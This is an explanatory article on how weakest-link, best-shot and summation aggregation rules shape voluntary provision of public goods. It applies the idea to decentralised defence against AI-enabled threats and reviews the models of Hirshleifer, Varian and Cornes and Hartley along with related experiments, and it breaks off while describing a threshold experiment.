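# Weakest-link, best-shot and summation public goods in defence against AI-enabled threats

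## What are weakest-link, best-shot and summation public goods?

Weakest-link, best-shot and summation public goods are shared benefits that economists classify by how the efforts of separate actors combine. In a summation good, everyone's effort adds to a common total. In a weakest-link good, everyone gets only as much as the least active contributor supplies, and in a best-shot good, everyone gets as much as the most active one supplies. Much of the interest in the distinction concerns protection. A flood wall, a vaccine and a cut in emissions can all protect people who did not pay for them, but the contributions to each combine differently.

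The distinction matters to a current dispute about how to defend against AI-enabled threats. These threats include cyberattacks, biological attacks, fraud and influence operations that AI makes cheaper or more effective, as well as unsafe conduct by AI developers, such as releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Advocates of decentralised defence, including Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, hold that many independent defenders can contain such threats without central command. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that some future technologies could be too destructive to leave to uncoordinated actors. Which view is closer to the truth depends on many things, including the strength of the attackers and the aggregation rule, which determines how individual efforts combine into the protection everyone gets. Adding independent defenders makes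 protection more likely if one defender's success protects everybody, but less likely if one defender's lapse exposes everybody.

### Public goods and free riding

A public good is a benefit that one person can enjoy without reducing it for others, and from which nobody can be excluded. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies cooperation between states, gives star-gazing as an example in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). One person's view of a meteor shower takes nothing from a neighbour's, and when a town dims its street lamps, the sky gets darker for everyone, including people who didn't pay for the new lamps. A fishery on the open sea is similar but is not a public good, because a fish that one boat lands is gone for the rest, and a licence system could in principle keep boats out.

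Because a public good benefits even people who do not pay for it, each of them has a reason to free ride, which means enjoying the good while leaving its cost to others. Free riding requires no ill will. An actor that weighs the full cost of its own effort against only its own share of the benefit will often do less than would be best for the group. The result is under-provision, a level of protection below the one that would maximise total benefit minus total cost. A public good can also cost more than it is worth to everyone together, in which case it is better not to provide it.

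Within a country, the state usually secures public goods by compulsion. It taxes people to pay for an army, in some countries conscripts them into it, and prosecutes those who refuse. A body that can compel actors to contribute, or restrict what they may do, is called a central authority. Countries have no central authority above them. The United Nations cannot levy taxes, and a state can stay out of a treaty it dislikes, as the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Countries therefore rely on voluntary provision, in which each actor decides for itself what to contribute to a public good. States have supplied some public goods readily this way and others hardly at all, and Barrett attributes much of the difference to how their efforts combine.

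### Sum, minimum and maximum

Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed cases where it is not. He imagined a low-lying island, Anarchia, where each inhabitant decides how high a dike to build along his own shore. If the sea rises above the lowest stretch of dike, it floods the whole island. An inhabitant who builds three metres high next to a neighbour who builds one metre therefore has only one metre of protection, and his extra two metres add nothing.

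His example of the opposite kind was missile defence. Several batteries guard a city against one incoming missile. If any of them hits it, everyone in the city survives, and the other batteries' near misses add no protection.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian illustrates all three cases with the defence of a walled city. In the first, the city has a single wall whose strength depends on the total work of its builders. In the second, the wall varies in height, and the defence is only as good as its lowest point. In the third, the city has several walls, and only the highest matters.

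Let x₁, x₂ and so on stand for the efforts of the individual actors, and X for the protection that all of them get. The aggregation rules are then:

- summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, the sum of all xᵢ
- weakest-link: X = min xᵢ
- best-shot: X = max xᵢ

Suppose three actors make efforts of 1, 4 and 7. The table gives X for that case and for a few changes to it.

| Efforts | Summation | Weakest-link | Best-shot |
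|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 7 | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| 2, 4, 7 (the least active adds one unit) | 13 | 2 | 7 |
| 1, 4, 8 (the most active adds one unit) | 13 | 1 | 8 |
| 4, 4, 4 (the same total, split evenly) | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 12 (the same total, from one actor) | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 0, 1, 4, 7 (a fourth actor joins and does nothing) | 12 | 0 | 7 |

Under summation, a unit of effort adds the same protection whoever contributes it. Under weakest-link, nine of the original twelve units are surplus, because the actors at 4 and 7 could both drop to 1 without making anyone less safe. Under best-shot, the five units from the two smaller contributors are surplus. An even split of the twelve units is the best arrangement for a weakest-link good and the worst for a best-shot good. The bottom row is important for decentralised defence because it shows that an idle newcomer doesn't change the sum or the maximum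 but reduces the minimum to zero.

X is an amount of protection, and how much safety it provides depends on the threat, so 12 in one column is not necessarily safer than 1 in another. A one-metre dike, for example, is plenty where the sea never rises by more than half a metre. Varian treats the chance that the defence holds as a separate function, P(X), which rises with X, though each further unit adds less than the one before.

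The aggregation rule has several names. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, call it the social composition function, and Barrett calls it the technology of supply. Liu and Sandler (2024), in *Public goods, group size, and provision aggregation*, call it the aggregator and find that how group size affects the amount of a good members supply depends on which aggregator applies.

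Many real defences are mixtures. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to his original article, gives a formula for cases in between. Rank the efforts from smallest to largest and attach a weight to each:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If every weight is 1, the good is a summation good. If the smallest effort has a weight of 1 and all the others 0, it is a weakest-link good. In a weaker-link good, the weights fall as the efforts rise, so the smallest effort has the most weight but the others still count. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, efforts of 1, 4 and 7 yield 1 + 2 + 1.75 = 4.75. In a better-shot good, the largest effort has the most weight, and the same weights in reverse order yield 0.25 + 2 + 7 = 9.25. Cornes and Hartley (2007) treat Hirshleifer's weakest-link and best-shot goods as the extreme cases of weaker-link and better-shot goods.

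In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks objects to the island story because a worried islander can also build an inland dike along the boundary with his neighbour. Suppose two owners each hold half of a square island. Each owner's shoreline is as long as two sides of the square, and the inland boundary is as long as one. By building three sides' worth of dike instead of two, the worried owner is safe whatever his neighbour does. This is wasteful, since the two may build five sides' worth where four would ring the island, but protection no longer equals the smallest effort. Brooks concludes that the theory's favourite example is a poor one. His objection also suggests a test for any defence described as weakest-link, which is whether an actor can protect itself from the others' failures and how much that would cost.

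### The same rules between states

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett applied the scheme to states and the problems they share, using the terms single best effort, weakest link and aggregate effort. In a review of the book, Anomaly (2009) describes a spectrum from goods that need only one country's effort to goods that need every country's.

Asteroid deflection is a single-best-effort good, because one successful deflection would save everybody. *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, a commentary from Resources written just after the Bali climate conference of 2007, gives the example of a massive asteroid due to strike the Earth in 25 years. It argues that the stakes are so high that a single country would find it worthwhile to pay the full cost. Anomaly is less confident about goods of this type in general, because the leaders of each capable country would rather another country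 bore the cost. Countries can also share the cost of a single best effort. European states jointly built the CERN particle physics laboratory under a 1953 treaty, although it would probably not have been worthwhile for any of them to build it alone.

Disease eradication is a weakest-link good. A disease is eradicated only when it no longer survives anywhere in nature, so one country's failure is enough to prevent eradication. The world has eradicated smallpox, but polio was still present in the borderland of Afghanistan and Pakistan when the *Resources* commentary appeared, and no effort in Sweden or Japan could make up for the trouble there. Anomaly concludes that every state has some reason to care about the stability of every other, since a failed state can become the weak link.

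Climate mitigation is an aggregate effort because it depends on total emissions, regardless of where cuts are made. At the time of the Bali conference, the two largest emitters, the United States and China, each accounted for no more than a quarter of emissions, so neither could solve the problem alone. Anomaly notes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to make a significant difference. Eradication is different because even a very small country can prevent it from succeeding.

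Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods compares public goods on four dimensions, one of which is the technology of supply. The second is the number of countries that share the good. Canada and the United States can clean up the Great Lakes more easily than the whole world can agree on the climate, in part because each can credibly threaten to stop if the other does. The third is whether supply is continuous, like emissions cuts, which can be any size; discrete, like the knowledge of how to make a vaccine; or binary, like eradication, which either happens or does not. The fourth is the costs and benefits, in total and for each country.

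These dimensions are easy to confuse. The island's dike and disease eradication are both weakest-link, but ten more centimetres on the lowest stretch of dike make the island a little safer, while a disease that survives in one last district can still spread again. Knowledge of how to make a vaccine is a discrete, best-shot good whatever the disease, but that does not determine whether anyone will develop it. The United States had reason enough to develop polio vaccines for its own sake, and the rest of the world now uses them. No rich country has the same reason to develop a vaccine for a disease that afflicts only the tropics. Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000 just 10 per cent of global research funds went to the 90 per cent of the disease burden that falls on the world's poorest people.

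### One threat, several stages of defence

Most threats involve more than one of these rules, because different stages of defence can follow different ones. Somebody has to find the asteroid, for example, before anybody can deflect it. Deflection is best-shot, but detection looks closer to summation, since telescopes that search different parts of the sky all add to one catalogue. Econ Focus' *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015) reported that scientists had still found only a fraction of the asteroids in the solar system. In 2013, one about 20 metres across surprised astronomers by exploding over Russia and injured as many as 1,500 people.

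Barrett classes defence against a bioterrorist attack as weakest-link because the release of a pathogen in any country leaves all the others vulnerable. Working out how to make a vaccine against the pathogen is best-shot. A stockpile of doses that a country keeps for its own citizens is hardly a global public good, because a dose protects whoever receives it and the owner can refuse to share. Barrett expects states to lean towards stockpiles because they can keep the benefit for themselves, whereas a state that spends on prevention gets only a fraction of the worldwide benefit and cannot count on other states to stop an attack.

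Defending computer networks also involves separate tasks, with different people finding a flaw in a program, writing the repair and installing it on every machine. Decentralised defenders may do one of these tasks very well and another badly, so a single verdict on decentralised defence against AI-enabled attacks would lump together tasks that have little in common.

Where an attack must get past every stage before it does any harm, a strong stage can make up for a weak one, as with Varian's several walls. A weakest-link stage that is almost certain to fail somewhere is then tolerable, provided that a sound best-shot stage follows it and works in time. A vaccine that arrives a year after a pathogen is released will prevent further deaths, but not those that occurred during that year.

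## What does each rule predict when nobody is compelled to contribute?

The aggregation rule fixes how much protection a given set of efforts yields, but it leaves open how much effort anyone will choose to make. Varian connects the two with a simple model. Actor i gains vᵢ if the defence holds and pays cᵢ for each unit of its own effort xᵢ, so its expected payoff is

vᵢ P(F) − cᵢ xᵢ

Here F is the aggregation rule, and P is the chance that the resulting protection is enough. Each actor chooses its own effort and takes the others' as given. Varian finds the Nash equilibrium, where no actor would gain by changing only its own effort. He then compares it with the optimum, the efforts that would maximise total benefits minus total costs.

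Suppose that ten actors share a defence. Each gains 10 (say, ten million dollars) if it holds, and a unit of effort costs 1. The chance that it holds is P = 1 − e^(−X), where X is the number of units of protection, so the chance that it fails is e^(−X). With no effort, it is certain to fail. One unit of protection cuts the chance of failure to 37 per cent and a second cuts it to 14 per cent, because each unit removes the same fraction of the remaining risk.

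An actor should keep adding effort while the next small amount is worth more to it than it costs, and stop when the two are equal, which economists call the first-order condition. With this choice of P, the rate at which extra protection reduces the chance of failure equals the chance of failure that remains. An actor whose effort adds directly to protection therefore stops when the chance of failure has fallen to c/v, which here is one in ten.

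### Summation

Under summation, each actor has no reason to add effort once the chance of failure is one in ten, regardless of whose effort lowered it. Voluntary effort therefore totals ln 10, or about 2.3 units, and the defence holds 90 per cent of the time. But each unit protects ten actors with 100 at stake between them, so the group benefits from further effort until the chance of failure is one in a hundred. That takes ln 100, or about 4.6 units, and the defence then holds 99 per cent of the time. The additional 2.3 units would bring the group an expected benefit of 9, but no single actor will supply them because its own share of that benefit is only 0.9.

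With identical actors, any division of the 2.3 units is an equilibrium. If one of the ten cares more than the rest and has a v of 20, it will supply all 3.0 units itself to bring the chance of failure down to one in twenty. The other nine will do nothing, because they already have more protection than they would have paid for. Varian's general result is that the actor with the highest ratio of benefit to cost determines the level of protection and everyone else free rides on it. That actor may not be the one with the lowest costs. If it had a v of 40 but paid 2 per unit, its ratio would still be 20, and it would spend 6 on effort that any of the others could have supplied for 3.

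Acting in turn can reduce protection. Suppose the actor with a v of 20 and a cost of 1 can go first and visibly commit to doing nothing. The others then bring the defence up to 90 per cent, which gives the first actor a payoff of 18 without contributing, compared with 16 if it had provided the defence itself. Varian shows that in a summation good, acting in turn never produces more protection than acting at once and sometimes produces less. The safest order is for the least keen actor to move first.

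### Weakest-link

Under weakest-link, no actor gains by contributing more than the lowest of the others. Up to a certain level, no actor gains by contributing less either, because that weakens the whole defence. With ten identical actors, that level is again where the chance of failure is one in ten, so all ten can settle at ln 10 each and the defence holds 90 per cent of the time.

This is also the optimum for the group. Raising the lowest point of the defence by one unit takes one unit from each of the ten actors, so the total contribution and the total benefit are both ten times those of a single actor. The ratio of benefit to contribution is therefore the same for the group as for each actor. Free riding disappears because no actor can leave the job to someone else.

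But every lower common level of effort is also an equilibrium. If nine actors have each made one unit of effort, the tenth gains nothing by making two, so all ten can stay at one unit, with a defence that holds 63 per cent of the time and a payoff of 5.3 each instead of 6.7. Likewise, no actor has a reason to start if the others have done nothing. Varian thinks it natural to expect the best of these equilibria, because everyone prefers it. He shows that it is the only equilibrium when actors choose one after another and can see earlier choices, since whoever goes first knows that the rest will match. When they choose simultaneously, it is an assumption, and Cornes and Hartley (2007) point out in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* that experiments have not supported it.

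The other problem is an actor with little at stake. If one of the ten has a v of 2, it stops contributing at about 0.7 units, when the chance of failure is one in two, and the others have no reason to contribute more. The defence then holds at most 50 per cent of the time. At the optimum it would hold about 89 per cent, because the group's benefits total 92 and a unit from everyone costs 10.

The remedy depends on which of these problems a real defence has. Ten identical actors stuck at a low level would all move up if each could be sure that the others would too. The actor with a v of 2 would refuse even with that assurance, because its payoff would fall from 0.3 to −0.4 at the optimum. It would have to be paid or forced.

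### Best-shot

Under best-shot, one actor's effort is enough. A lone supplier stops at ln 10, the same total the whole group reaches under summation. The optimum is again ln 100, all of it from one actor. The table compares these results, using the best of the many equilibria for weakest-link. Its last two columns give the whole group's expected benefit minus its costs.

| Case | Voluntary: holds | Optimum: holds | Voluntary: net benefit | Optimum: net benefit |
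|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 90% | 99% | 87.7 | 94.4 |
| Weakest-link, identical actors | 90% | 90% | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| Weakest-link, one actor with v = 2 | 50% | 89% | 39.1 | 59.8 |
| Best-shot | 90% | 99% | 87.7 | 94.4 |

An efficient level of protection isn't necessarily a safe one. In the second row, voluntary provision does as well as a central planner could, but the defence still fails one time in ten because weakest-link protection takes so many resources. Ten actors contribute a total of 23 units to reach 90 per cent protection, whereas a summation good would need 2.3.

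Under best-shot, the actor with the highest ratio of benefit to cost will not necessarily supply the good. Varian treats best-shot as equivalent to summation and concludes that it will. But under summation, an actor dissatisfied with someone else's effort can top it up, whereas under best-shot it has to start again from nothing. In the example, an actor that supplies the good itself gets 9 − 2.3 = 6.7, so it will stay idle if somebody else has already made the chance of success 67 per cent or more. Suppose one of the ten has a v of only 4. Acting alone, it would bring the defence to 75 per cent. If it does so, the other nine each get 7.5 without contributing, which is more than 6.7, so they stay idle. The actor that values the defence least then protects everybody, and does so less well than any of the others would have.

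Cornes and Hartley show that, in general, any actor whose preferred effort is high enough to keep all the others idle can be the sole supplier, and there is one equilibrium for each such actor. With ten identical actors there are ten equilibria, and the model gives no basis for choosing among them.

### Who pays for an all-or-nothing good?

Some public goods are supplied either in full or not at all, so the question is whether anyone will pay for them rather than how much effort each country will make. Barrett's test, in his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, ranks countries by how much they would benefit and compares the largest benefit, B1, with the cost of the good, C. If B1 is greater than C, at least one country would be better off paying the entire cost than going without, so the good will probably be supplied.

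A polio vaccine was worth more to the United States (country 1) than it cost to develop, so B1 exceeded C. An American charity, the March of Dimes, funded the research on both Jonas Salk's injected vaccine and Albert Sabin's oral one. If C is greater than B1 but smaller than the combined benefit to all countries, no country will pay for the good alone. Barrett still thinks it is likely to be supplied if countries coordinate their contributions, as they have for ITER, the experimental fusion reactor. In the ten-actor example, any of the ten might pay for a job that costs 8, a job that costs 50 needs a joint fund, and a job that costs 150 is not worth doing.

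Barrett's "probably" allows for the case where several actors stand to gain more than C and each would rather that another paid. If only one country stands to gain that much, it has no reason to wait for another to pay.

Andreas Diekmann named this situation and gave it its standard form in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Each of n actors either does the job at cost c or does nothing. If at least one acts, everybody gets v. If several act, each of them bears the full cost. There are n equilibria with exactly one volunteer, but Diekmann (1993) notes that the actors usually cannot reach any of them without coordination. When the actors are all alike and cannot confer, the remaining equilibrium is for each to act with the same probability.

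To find it, let q be the probability that an actor stays idle. Acting gives a certain payoff of v − c. Staying idle gives v unless all n − 1 others are idle too, so it is worth v(1 − q^(n−1)). An actor will leave its choice to chance only if the two are equal, which means that

q^(n−1) = c/v, and so q = (c/v)^(1/(n−1))

The chance that nobody acts is q^n, or (c/v)^(n/(n−1)).

Suppose v is 10 and c, now the cost of the whole job, is 1. With two actors, each volunteers 90 per cent of the time, and the job goes undone 1 per cent of the time. With ten, each volunteers only 23 per cent of the time, and the job goes undone nearly 8 per cent of the time. The chance that nobody does the job keeps rising towards 10 per cent as more actors capable of doing it join the group.

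The actors themselves are no worse off for this. Each expects a payoff of 9 whatever the size of the group, because it contributes less often in a bigger one. But each would also get 9 by contributing for certain, so it gains nothing from the presence of others, and Diekmann describes the payoffs of this equilibrium as very low. As the group grows, the losses fall on people who depend on the defence but cannot supply it.

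How far the result carries over depends on details that may well differ between defences. According to Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, it still holds if several people offer to act but only one has to bear the cost. Weesie and Franzen (1998) find that actors volunteer more readily if those who act split the cost equally. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) shows that a larger group can even be more likely to get the job done if the cost per volunteer starts low and falls fast enough as others join in. In *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (1994), Weesie considers actors who can see one another, and finds that they wait for someone else to act. Somebody eventually does, but the delay does harm, and against a fast-moving threat it may cause most of the damage.

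The calculation also assumes that nobody wants to be the volunteer, but some people do. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, call them "let-me-do-it" types and credit them with the success of Wikipedia and Linux, neither of which looks sustainable if contributors only weigh their effort against its consequences. A minority of such people is enough for a best-shot good, which needs one volunteer, but they are little help with a weakest-link good, which needs nearly everyone.

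### What more actors do

In Varian's model, adding more identical actors doesn't change the level of voluntary protection, either under summation or in the best weakest-link equilibrium. Fifty actors with a v of 10 still stop at 90 per cent. The optimal level also stays the same under weakest-link, but under summation it rises from 99 per cent with ten actors to 99.8 per cent with fifty, because each unit of effort protects more people. The shortfall under summation therefore grows even though the group's total effort is unchanged.

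Real actors differ, which makes the number of actors matter a great deal. Suppose each actor has a 5 per cent chance of being careless, with a v of 2. The chance of at least one careless actor is 40 per cent among ten actors and 92 per cent among fifty. Under weakest-link, one is enough to lower the defence from 90 per cent to 50 at best. Suppose instead that each actor has a 5 per cent chance of being keen, with a v of 20. The chances of having at least one are the same, but under summation one is enough to raise the defence from 90 per cent to 95. Varian states that, as the number of actors grows, summation systems tend to become more reliable and weakest-link systems less so. A larger group is likely to contain more extreme members, and summation depends on the member with the highest v, while weakest-link depends on the one with the lowest.

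Increasing the size of a group has two opposing effects on a best-shot good. A larger group is more likely to include someone with a low cost of contributing, but each member has more reason to leave the job to others. In *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) study the case in which each actor knows only its own cost. They find that the chance of success need not rise steadily with group size, though the average member's welfare always does. In a very large group, each member can expect to do as well as an actor with the lowest possible cost would do alone.

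### Weaker links and better shots

Following a suggestion that Richard Cornes made in 1993, Cornes and Hartley use a single formula to cover all three rules and the weaker-link and better-shot goods between them. Leaving out the weights they allow for each actor, it is

X = (x₁^r + x₂^r + … + xₙ^r)^(1/r)

When r is 1, X is the sum of the efforts. As r rises, X approaches the largest effort, and as r falls towards minus infinity, X approaches the smallest. For efforts of 1, 4 and 7, X is 12 when r is 1, just over 7 when r is 10, and almost exactly 1 when r is −10. Values of r below 1 describe weaker-link goods. When r is −1, for example, a small addition from the actor whose effort is 1 raises X 49 times as much as the same addition from the actor whose effort is 7. Values above 1 describe better-shot goods, and when r is 2, the first actor's addition raises X a seventh as much as the other's.

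A good that is very nearly weakest-link need not behave like a weakest-link good. For r below 1, Cornes and Hartley find only one equilibrium with any protection, so actors no longer have to choose among many common levels. But as r falls and the rule approaches the strict minimum, that equilibrium approaches an outcome worse than the best equilibrium of the weakest-link game, and the outcome worsens as the number of actors grows. Applied to identical actors with a v of 10 and a c of 1, their argument gives a defence that holds 80 per cent of the time with two actors, 50 per cent with five, and not at all with ten.

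Under the strict minimum, an actor that cuts its effort slightly lowers the whole defence by the same amount. If the rule is even slightly soft and all ten actors contribute equally, no single actor is the weakest link, so the same cut lowers protection by only about a tenth as much. Each actor then weighs all the effort it saves against about a tenth of the damage, so free riding returns. The good outcome for identical actors under weakest-link therefore depends on the minimum being exact, which is hard to believe of most defences.

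For better-shot goods, in the cases Cornes and Hartley solve, the equilibria are the same as under best-shot once r is high enough, barring ties. One actor supplies the good and the rest contribute nothing.

Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, analyse games in which two countries each supply zero, one or two units at a cost of 2 per unit. In one weaker-link game, a single unit from one country is worth 3 to each of them, a unit from both is worth 4, and two units from both are worth 8. Both countries would do best if each supplied two units, for a net payoff of 4 each. In equilibrium, however, one country supplies one unit and the other supplies none, for payoffs of 1 and 3. In a second game, the lone unit is worth only 2, and a few other values change slightly. This game has seven equilibria, including the one in which both countries supply two units. A weaker-link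 good can therefore produce free riding or full cooperation, depending on how much one country's contribution achieves alone.

Arce and Sandler also find a milder form of free riding, which they call easy riding, where a country contributes something but less than its partner. In their better-shot game, an easy rider that supplies one unit while its partner supplies two is as well off as if it had supplied none, and its partner is better off by 2. They class polio vaccine, which Barrett uses as an example of best-shot, as a better-shot good because the second vaccine brought benefits that the first did not. Adding a third country to their first weaker-link game creates new equilibria with far more effort, the opposite of what Cornes and Hartley find for larger groups. Arce and Sandler chose their numbers for illustration and warn that generalising from them is difficult, so the effect of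 group size on weaker-link goods is best treated as open.

### Private information and unequal budgets

In Varian's model, actors know one another's costs and benefits. When they don't, weakest-link provision suffers badly, because an actor's effort is wasted whenever somebody else does less. Suppose an actor in the ten-actor example thinks there is only an even chance that all the others will at least match its effort. Any extra effort then helps only half the time, so the actor stops adding more once the chance of failure has fallen to one in five, instead of one in ten. The others, reasoning the same way, have cause to expect less effort from it.

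Barbieri and Malueg (2011), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, give an example in which the ideal amount of the good would be 1 if effort were free. When costs are low for most actors (averaging about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1), their formula gives an expected amount of 0.82 for two actors and 0.09 for ten. If everyone's costs were known, the best equilibrium would give 0.83 for two and 0.50 for ten. Not knowing each other's costs therefore barely reduces the expected amount with two actors, but removes most of it with ten, even though nearly all of them could contribute at low cost.

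Talking beforehand can help, since nobody in a weakest-link group gains by misleading the others into wasted effort. In the same model, actors who can report their exact costs do as well as they would with full information, but those who can report only whether their situation is favourable cannot be relied on to tell the truth. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods*, add that lowering even one actor's likely costs benefits every actor.

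Varian also assumes that actors can afford whatever effort they choose. He defends this for computer systems, where he thinks costs and the chance of failure matter more than income. The assumption is harder to defend for states, some of which lack the means to contribute. Under the weakest-link rule, their inability does as much harm as a refusal would. Barrett describes such a case in his account of smallpox for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods. Eradication saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, and once the disease had gone everywhere else, the last country had a strong incentive to eliminate it too. If only incentives mattered, coordination should have been enough. But some poor countries lacked the means, and the campaign nearly failed, even with about $98 million in foreign aid.

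Under summation, by contrast, shifting income among actors does not change total provision if they all contribute both before and after the shift. Cornes and Hartley (2006) prove this in the working paper behind their article. Those who receive money raise their contributions by exactly as much as the others cut theirs.

Under best-shot, inequality can help everyone. In an example from Cornes and Hartley, two actors have incomes of 8 each, and each one's payoff is the money it keeps multiplied by the amount of the good. If the first actor supplies the good, it spends 4, and the payoffs are 16 for itself and 32 for the free rider. If it instead gives 4 to the second actor, the second supplies 6 units, and the payoffs rise to 24 for the first and 36 for the second. The gift also determines which actor supplies the good, because the poorer actor would no longer supply enough for the richer one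 to choose to contribute nothing.

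## Do people behave as the theory predicts?

In theory, free riding should be least common under weakest-link and most common under best-shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in 1989 in experiments with all three kinds of good. In sequential play, the second player saw the first player's contribution before choosing, and the results strongly confirmed the theory under all three rules. In sealed-bid play, where both players chose at the same time, they only partly reached the theoretical ideal. Under weakest-link, this shortfall fits Varian's analysis, in which players are guaranteed to reach the best equilibrium only if they act in turn.

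These players were in pairs, which is the easiest case for a weakest-link good. Later experiments found that the best-shot prediction holds up well when people know each other's payoffs, but that the accuracy of the weakest-link prediction depends heavily on group size.

### Who pays for a best-shot good?

In *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, the economist David Levine describes Harrison and Hirshleifer's best-shot game, in which each player received $3.70 if the larger of the two contributions was $3.28. A player who contributed that amount alone kept $0.42, the most a lone contributor could keep, while the partner kept the full $3.70. A first mover who contributed nothing could therefore expect the second mover to contribute. According to Levine, this is more or less what happened.

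In *Considerations of Fairness and Strategy* (1992), Vesna Prasnikar and Alvin Roth varied Harrison and Hirshleifer's design. Harrison and Hirshleifer had not told players their partner's payoffs, but players alternated roles and so could work out that the payoffs were the same. Prasnikar and Roth kept each player in one role for all ten games. When they told players that both sides faced the same payoffs, first movers contributed nothing in the last eight games. When they told players only their own payoffs, most pairs still ended up with one person paying $3.28 and the other paying nothing, but the first mover paid in over half of these cases. Levine points out that a first mover who pays never finds out that the partner would have paid.

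It's somewhat surprising that second movers accept this. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People often reject very unequal offers. Prasnikar and Roth explain the difference by what happens to a first mover who is more generous than the theory predicts. A generous offer in the ultimatum game is more likely to be accepted, whereas a generous contribution in the best-shot game gives the partner a reason to contribute nothing.

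Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002) tested this explanation in *What Makes an Allocation Fair?* with 126 students, who played 14 rounds in pairs with changing partners. Players bought units of a public good at 10 cents each. One group played best-shot and another played summation, with partners choosing in turn. A third group played summation with partners choosing simultaneously. In all three games, the theory predicts that one player will buy eight or nine units and the other none, and on Prasnikar and Roth's account that outcome should be stable. But over the last five rounds it occurred in 61 per cent of the best-shot games, 17 per cent of the sequential summation games and 1 per cent of the simultaneous ones.

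Andreoni and colleagues conclude that people resist an unequal outcome when there is an alternative that is more equal and better for whoever is losing out. Summation offers such an alternative, because two players who buy four units each get as much of the good as they would if one of them bought all eight. Under best-shot, an even split wastes half the money.

Overall, however, the theory was roughly right about how much people would provide. In all three games, the average amount of the good over the last five rounds was between 6.5 and 7.4 units, far below the 17 units that would have maximised a pair's combined earnings. Under summation, though, the theory was badly wrong about who would provide the good.

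### Why do large weakest-link groups fail?

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known weakest-link experiment. Players repeatedly chose an effort level without communicating, and everyone's earnings rose with the lowest effort in the group. In groups of 14 to 16, the minimum fell to the lowest level allowed, while most fixed pairs reached the highest.

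In weakest-link games, large groups fail to coordinate on the equilibrium with the highest effort because each member has to be confident that all the others will choose high effort. Free riding can't explain this failure, since that equilibrium exists and everyone prefers it.

Suppose a unit of effort costs 1, and every member earns 2 for each unit of the lowest effort in the group. Raising your effort by one unit is then worthwhile if you think there is a more than 50 per cent chance that everyone else will choose at least that much. With one partner, you need to be just over 50 per cent sure of that partner, but with 14 others who choose independently, you need to be about 95 per cent sure of each one. If the group sees after a round that the lowest effort was 3, anyone who chose 6 has paid for three useless units and has good reason to cut back.

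Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, also attributes the pattern to strategic uncertainty, or not knowing what the other players will do. The usual methods for choosing among Nash equilibria do not account for it, so he draws on the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith to propose a model in which players adapt from round to round.

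Gillet and Van Vugt report that Hirshleifer's prediction of efficient weakest-link provision held in two-player games and did fairly well with three players, but began to fail with more than three. This seriously limits the optimistic result for identical actors.

### What restores high effort?

If large groups fail because their members lack confidence in one another, rather than because they want to free ride, it should be possible to help them without changing anyone's payoffs. Roberto Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, started with pairs, let them get used to making a high effort, and then added members slowly. Some of these groups kept making much more effort than groups that had been large from the start. Seeing the group's history mattered because it gave newcomers reason to expect high effort from the others.

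Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2016), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, let players choose whom to interact with. Both medium-sized and large groups then reached the efficient equilibrium. In early rounds, players who made a high effort shut out those who didn't, and the excluded players raised their effort to get back in.

*Excludability* (Croson, Fatas and colleagues, 2015) tested a harsher version, in which the lowest contributor lost access to the good, under all three rules. Contributions rose under each rule, but under weakest-link they rose a lot only when the excluded player's share went to the remaining members.

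Exclusion is a powerful remedy, but it works only if the group can cut off a careless member. A company can disconnect a supplier with poor security, for example, but the islanders of Anarchia have no way to cut off a neighbour with a low dike.

Money also helps. In *A Change Would Do You Good* (2006), Jordi Brandts and David Cooper gave groups of "employees" a small bonus for coordinating, and raised it after effort fell to a low level. Effort rose, but large increases in the bonus worked no better than small ones, and when the bonus was later cut, effort mostly stayed up. This makes sense if a higher bonus works mainly as a signal for everybody to raise their effort at the same time. In *It's What You Say, Not What You Pay* (2007), Brandts and Cooper gave managers a choice of tools and found that messages to employees worked better than higher bonuses. The most effective messages asked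 for a specific high effort and explained that everybody would benefit from it.

The players in these games mostly had identical payoffs, so we can't learn much from the results about members who have little to gain from the good, such as the actor with a v of 2 in the ten-actor example.

### What happens when nobody knows how much is enough?

In the experiments so far, players knew exactly what each level of effort would achieve. Real defenders rarely know this. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) studied how 580 students in Vienna, in groups of ten, behaved without this knowledge.

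Each student had 20 tokens. The first ten cost €0.10 each to contribute and the next ten cost €0.50 each. Every contributed token paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but the main incentive was that every member lost €15 if the group missed a threshold. Under weakest-link, each member had to contribute at least the threshold amount, while under summation only the total counted. Some groups knew that the threshold was 15 tokens per person (150 in total under summation). Others knew only that it was somewhere between 10 and 20 per person (100 and 200 in total), with every whole number equally likely.

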